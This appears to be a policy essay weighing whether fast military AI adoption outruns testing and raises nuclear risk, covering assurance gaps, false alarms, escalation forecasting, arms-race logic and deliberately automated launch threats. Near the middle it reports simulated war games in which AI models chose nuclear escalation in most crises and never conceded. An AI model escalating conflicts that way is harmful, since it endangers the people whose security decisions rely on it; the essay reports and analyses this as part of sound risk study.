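Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Hegseth has ordered faster adoption, and Shanahan and Kimball warn about its pace. Correll told an intelligence conference in August 2026 that AI is already part of conflict, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. It is less clear what the acceleration consists of. GenAI.mil's two million users may be using it for only a few kinds of work, most of which have little connection to weapons.

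Participants in the 2026 roundtable of the Federation of American Scientists hold the second premise, and GAO's figures on the Pentagon's test office are consistent with it. The official answer is that the armed forces can have both speed and reliability. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 orders the Pentagon to adopt advanced systems faster while making them reliable, steerable, controllable and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). The memorandum also gives the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons.

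Both aims can be met if the new tools need little testing or if testers get faster. But ordering that systems be made reliable doesn't show that they are reliable. The second premise is probably true of military AI in general, although most of the public evidence is about testing capacity rather than how many untested systems are in use.

### Why a general gap need not be a nuclear one

Suppose DoD has 100 AI tools, and 90 of them have adequate assurance, including all ten that bear on nuclear decisions. A year later it has 400 tools, and 200 have adequate assurance, including the same ten. The number without adequate assurance has risen from 10 to 200, so the first two premises are true, but the third is false.

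Rebecca Grant of the Lexington Institute, a defence think tank, defends the nuclear enterprise in a Fox News opinion article, stressing that the Air Force has an extensive nuclear certification and surety process. Much of NC3 is also too old to run AI, and participants with government experience told a Federation of American Scientists workshop in 2025 that people in NC3 are unwilling to take risks. Hays says the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

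Shanahan makes the fullest case for the third premise in his Arms Control Association article. He concedes there is no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures, but he calls indirect integration through nuclear-adjacent systems "all but certain".

Even if he is right, that shows only that AI will influence nuclear decisions. The third premise also requires that the AI lack the assurance such influence calls for. There is good reason to expect this, because testers examine a tool for its owner's intended use, while the assurance it needs depends on everyone who relies on its output. When a nuclear planner starts relying on a conventional intelligence tool, the tool needs more assurance, but the test evidence stays the same. Unless someone then reassesses the tool, its assurance will fall short even if every office has followed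 its own rules.

Whether certification prevents this depends on how the AI reaches the decision.

**Shared sensors and data.** The documented case is the machine-learning software that sorts satellite images used in targeting. Hays describes a possible second case, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a DoD programme that is connecting sensors, weapons and commanders across the armed services. The programme serves conventional operations, but Hays considers its automated threat detection and data sharing directly relevant to NC3. The Air Force's contribution, the Advanced Battle Management System, has not formally entered nuclear operations.

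Certification should work fairly well for missile warning, because a new data feed has to connect to a certified system and someone can refuse the connection. It is probably weaker for planning, because a planner can use an image without connecting anything to a certified system, and the public surety rules appear not to cover the software that sorted the image.

**Shared commanders.** The people who would assess a nuclear warning also follow conventional operations and read ordinary intelligence. Their view of a crisis affects how they interpret an alarm. In the earlier false-alarm calculation, the same alarm had about a 0.1% chance of being real in ordinary times and about a 50% chance in a severe crisis.

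If a faulty AI summary of conventional intelligence wrongly convinces the officers that such a crisis has begun, a false alarm becomes about 500 times more credible to them, even though the warning system is working as certified. Nuclear certification cannot prevent this, because the error is in what the officers already believe.

Bad intelligence from people can do the same, and Shanahan accepts that some of these effects may differ little from those before AI. But AI may make the problem worse by repeating one error in many briefings that seem independent.

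**Faster conventional war.** RAND, a research organisation, studied non-nuclear command systems for Britain's Foreign Office and judged the current balance of trends "potentially destabilising". If a government doubts that its command network and retaliatory forces would survive an attack, it has a reason to strike first. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin gives the example of a country that authorises an AI system to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve nuclear forces, their owner could see the attack as the start of a nuclear one.

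Nuclear certification would not stop this, because the AI in Lin's example is not part of nuclear command. Ordinary assurance might not stop it either, because the AI could hit exactly the intended satellites and pass every test of accuracy. The example shows that AI can raise nuclear risk, but it supports the third premise only if assurance includes studying how an adversary would interpret the system's actions.

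**Function creep.** Participants in the 2025 workshop pointed out that people carry a model from conventional to nuclear work as using AI becomes normal, without the model needing any agency of its own. Fast-moving crises could encourage this. Tong Zhao, a researcher at Princeton, said that extremely compressed timelines may give military planners stronger incentives to rely on AI, according to Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time*. Old equipment offers little protection, because an officer can read an AI summary written elsewhere even if the launch centre has no new computers. However, no public record describes a tool that entered American nuclear planning this way without review.

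The slowness of NC3 may also be temporary. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies* reports that STRATCOM has invited companies and universities to join an "NC3 Innovation Alliance". According to the Federation of American Scientists memo on risk assessment, AI will probably play a larger role first in early-warning sensors and decision aids, two of the uses closest to the President. New equipment would still have to pass certification, so these plans do not show that a shortfall will follow.

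The third premise is therefore most convincing for intelligence and planning, where AI is already in use and separate certification seems thin, and least convincing for certified warning and launch equipment. Even for the satellite images, no public evidence shows whether the software was tested well enough for nuclear targeting, so the premise is plausible but unproved.

### Whether AI raises or lowers nuclear risk

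*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) defends the fourth premise, arguing that current AI can magnify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overload leaders with information in a crisis. Shanahan also thinks the risks are likely to outweigh the benefits, but he is considering much faster nuclear decisions with less human involvement. A slow, advisory tool with poor test evidence would need a separate argument.

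The opposing case begins with the claim that an AI tool should be compared with today's equipment and tired human analysts, not with a perfect system. Austin Long expects only a modest risk of AI false alarms by that standard. If he is right, a tool with incomplete assurance could still make nuclear war less likely.

#### Fewer false alarms

Hays reports that the military is already exploring AI that distinguishes real threats from space debris and solar reflections. But the risk depends on what share of false alarms officers believe, as well as on how many there are. Suppose the present system raises ten serious false alarms a year and officers wrongly accept one in 1,000, or one per century on average. If AI cuts the false alarms to one a year and officers stay equally sceptical, they accept one per 1,000 years. If greater trust in the system leads them to accept one in 100, the rate returns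 to one per century.

Supporters of AI can reply that officers who receive fewer alarms have more time for each one, and that training can keep them sceptical. Both are reasonable hopes that exercises could test.

Lin argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one, since a realistic simulation contains everything the AI would check for. His conclusion depends on where the AI gets its data. The real sensors showed no launches in 1979, so an AI connected directly to them could have detected the contradiction, while one that received only the corrupted display data could not have.

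#### Stronger cyber defence

AI can search NC3 software for weaknesses before an enemy finds them. This may be the best argument for early adoption, because an engineer can confirm a reported weakness before changing anything. A false report wastes time but does not disable a warning link. Delay also carries a clear risk, as Correll warns that adversaries may use AI to improve their cyberattacks.

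The benefit is harder to get when the AI acts on its own. Hays thinks AI could detect jamming or an intrusion, reroute messages and restore links faster than people. But he also lists a medium risk that automatic rerouting might bypass key decision-makers and so shift authority in practice. Yet a human who has to approve each change may be too slow to save the network. Fixed rules that always keep the President's links open would reduce this conflict between speed and human control, though an attacker might then concentrate on those links.

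#### More time for leaders

If AI assesses a launch sooner, the President has more time to decide. But participants in the 2025 workshop noted that governments can create decision time in other ways, some perhaps less risky. One would be to give up the option of launching on warning.

A participant in the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable added that slowness can calm a crisis by giving diplomats and other human channels time to work. Supporters of AI can answer that a President may refuse to give up launch on warning, in which case faster analysis might be one of the few ways to gain even a minute. That is a good argument for assessing sensor data faster, but a weak one for speeding up recommendations about what to do next.

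#### Better forecasts of escalation

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants AI to help planners predict how an enemy would respond. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), first published in RealClear Defense, he rejects any AI authority over nuclear use. He proposes a model built on profiles of Chinese leaders, their assumed goals and the forces on both sides. He treats its predictions as one input among several.

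In Peters's invented example, the United States destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the American base in Guam and a 2% chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii. Peters argues that if AI predicts such reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

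His conclusion depends on that "if", which would be very hard to establish. By the 3/*n* rule, planners would need about 25 comparable crises without a nuclear response to show that the total nuclear risk was no higher than the model's 12%, and almost no comparable crises have occurred. Current chatbots would also be a poor starting point. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that no model ever made a concession in the King's College London games, and that nuclear threats usually led the other model to escalate. A model that behaves this way might underestimate the chance that China would do nothing.

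Peters could rightly reply that human forecasters face the same lack of data, and that a model's estimate is at least explicit. But a figure of 68% can look like a measurement even when it is a guess. It would be safer to use such a model to find possible reactions that planners had overlooked than to estimate probabilities.

### What delay costs

If AI would make warning systems safer, every year of testing leaves leaders with the riskier old system. Conventional equipment can cause serious false alarms too, as a faulty 46-cent chip did in 1980. Whether this is a good reason to hurry depends on how likely the new system is to have a hidden fault. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance each year of a dangerous false warning reaching the President. A new AI tool would cut this to 1% if it works as hoped, but a hidden fault would raise it to 10%.

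| Chance that the untested tool has the fault | Yearly risk if the forces use it now | Yearly risk if they wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.45% | 2% |
| 11% | About 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 2% |

Waiting is the safer choice if the chance of a hidden fault is above about 11%. Delay has downsides too, but nobody can say whether they outweigh those of haste without some idea of how likely a fault is, and testing is the main way to find out.

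The comparison also leaves out improvements that don't involve AI. In 1980, a simple check on outgoing messages would probably have caught the faulty chip's errors. New satellites, backup links and message checks can reduce the risks of old equipment while testers work on the AI.

### Fielding as a form of testing

Some supporters of faster adoption argue that supervised use is the best test of a system. The argument has some merit because laboratories can't reproduce every condition, and the 2026 roundtable supported repeated testing with engineers and operators closely involved.

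A "shadow" trial would be the safest version. Engineers compare the AI's assessments of live data with the existing system's, but no commander sees the AI's answers, so a false alarm would do no harm. One year without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, that the tool raises no more than three a year under similar conditions. Ten such years would lower the limit to about one every three years. If the supplier replaced the model, most of that evidence would no longer apply.

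Even a long trial would reveal little about how the tool detects a large attack, because none would occur. It also couldn't show how officers respond to the tool's advice, because they would never see it. Supporters of supervised use can reasonably say that people have to work with a tool at some point. Exercises let them do this without affecting real decisions, but lack the pressure of a crisis.

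Live use counts as testing only if someone records the errors, keeps the version fixed and has the power to withdraw the tool. Otherwise, a year without reported problems may just mean nobody was looking for them. The existing system also has to stay in control during the trial, or an error could cause the harm the test was supposed to prevent.

### The race with China and Russia

Grant ends her article with the race argument, writing that airmen should think about how AI can strengthen deterrence and that "if we don't, China will." Whether a Chinese lead would endanger the United States depends on what the AI does.

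A race to deploy AI makes little sense for warning systems. If China used AI to make its missile warning more accurate, it would be less likely to mistake something harmless for an American attack, and the United States would be safer. If China rushed a faulty warning tool into service, Americans would be in more danger, but a faulty American tool would not protect them.

The argument is much stronger for AI that gives one side an advantage at the other's expense. Lin and Shanahan both worry about AI that could find missile submarines, which countries rely on to retaliate after a surprise attack. A country that fell far behind might fear losing its ability to retaliate. But it could respond with quieter submarines, better decoys or its own detection research, without using a poorly tested tool in nuclear command.

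Supporters of faster deployment can reply that the military doesn't develop these capabilities separately. Engineers and commanders apply lessons from one AI project to another, so a cautious department might fall behind in conventional war too, and a defeat there could force a President into a nuclear crisis. This is a serious argument for learning quickly in conventional uses, where mistakes are easier to discover and correct, but a much weaker one for relaxing nuclear certification.

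Arms-race motives can also support the claim that a gap is growing. Ankit Panda's paper for the 2026 roundtable warns that they encourage organisations to rush deployment and cut corners on certification and testing. An article from the Irregular Warfare Center cites analysts who say that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan frames competition entirely as a race and does not address how its policies apply to nuclear command. The article also accuses China of building capabilities while declining to define their limits.

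Fear can keep both sides racing even when neither has done anything reckless. Participants in the 2025 workshop worried that states might assume the worst, for example that a rival had connected automated launch to its warning sensors. Shanahan agrees that the mere perception of AI in nuclear command could be destabilising.

Lin doubts that states could verify limits on one another's AI even with very intrusive inspections, so he suggests that each country limit its own risky uses. By reducing false alarms, testing a warning system makes a mistaken launch, and the retaliation that would follow, less likely. A country gets this benefit whether or not its rivals test their own systems, so the race argument doesn't justify skipping the tests.

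### Automating a nuclear threat on purpose

A government might automate a nuclear threat because it wants the added risk, whereas the argument so far treats AI's effect on nuclear risk as a mistake or an unwanted side effect. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains why. Threats against another nuclear power are often unconvincing because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. A leader could make such a threat more believable by handing the decision to a machine that will launch automatically if the enemy crosses a stated line, since the enemy could no longer count on the leader to back down.

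An experiment tested the idea on more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that humans controlled the threatened launch, while others read that an automated system would attack if Russian sensors detected an intervention.

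Automation made members of the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch. It made members of parliament nine points more likely to support backing down, but they did not on average find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates, and that this made some of them more cautious.

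The politicians' result is also imprecise. A simple comparison of two groups of 50 would have a margin of error of up to about 20 points, so a difference of nine could easily be due to chance. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the academic paper behind the article, calls the evidence for an added effect of automation "somewhat inconsistent". It also finds a drawback for the country making the threat. Compared with a vague threat, an automated one made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament.

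Survey answers may be a poor guide to decisions in a real crisis, but the argument does not depend on a large effect, because a leader who is losing a conventional war may accept terrible risks for a small advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a government might automate retaliation because it fears an attack that would kill its leaders, or because AI has made conventional war so fast that the government expects a sudden defeat.

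New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* considers full automation unlikely because leaders would refuse to give up such an important power, but acknowledges the Soviet Perimetr system as a counterexample. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American arms control officials, says the United States has no need for an automated nuclear chain of command but Russia does. Schwartz and Horowitz agree that most leaders are unlikely to fully automate, but point out that a leader might falsely claim to have done so and that other governments would struggle to check.

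Better assurance would not prevent this. Testing could make an automated system less likely to launch by accident, but it would also make the system a more dependable threat. If a government wanted its enemy to fear an accident, it might prefer a system that looked unreliable. A country could therefore close its assurance gap and still increase the risk of nuclear war.

Schwartz and Horowitz propose other remedies. Nuclear-armed states could strengthen their retaliatory forces, so that fewer of them feel they need to automate. Governments could threaten sanctions against any country that builds such a system, and NATO could rehearse its response to an automated threat. They also favour a binding ban on automated launch, written into each country's law, although they admit that verifying it might be impossible.
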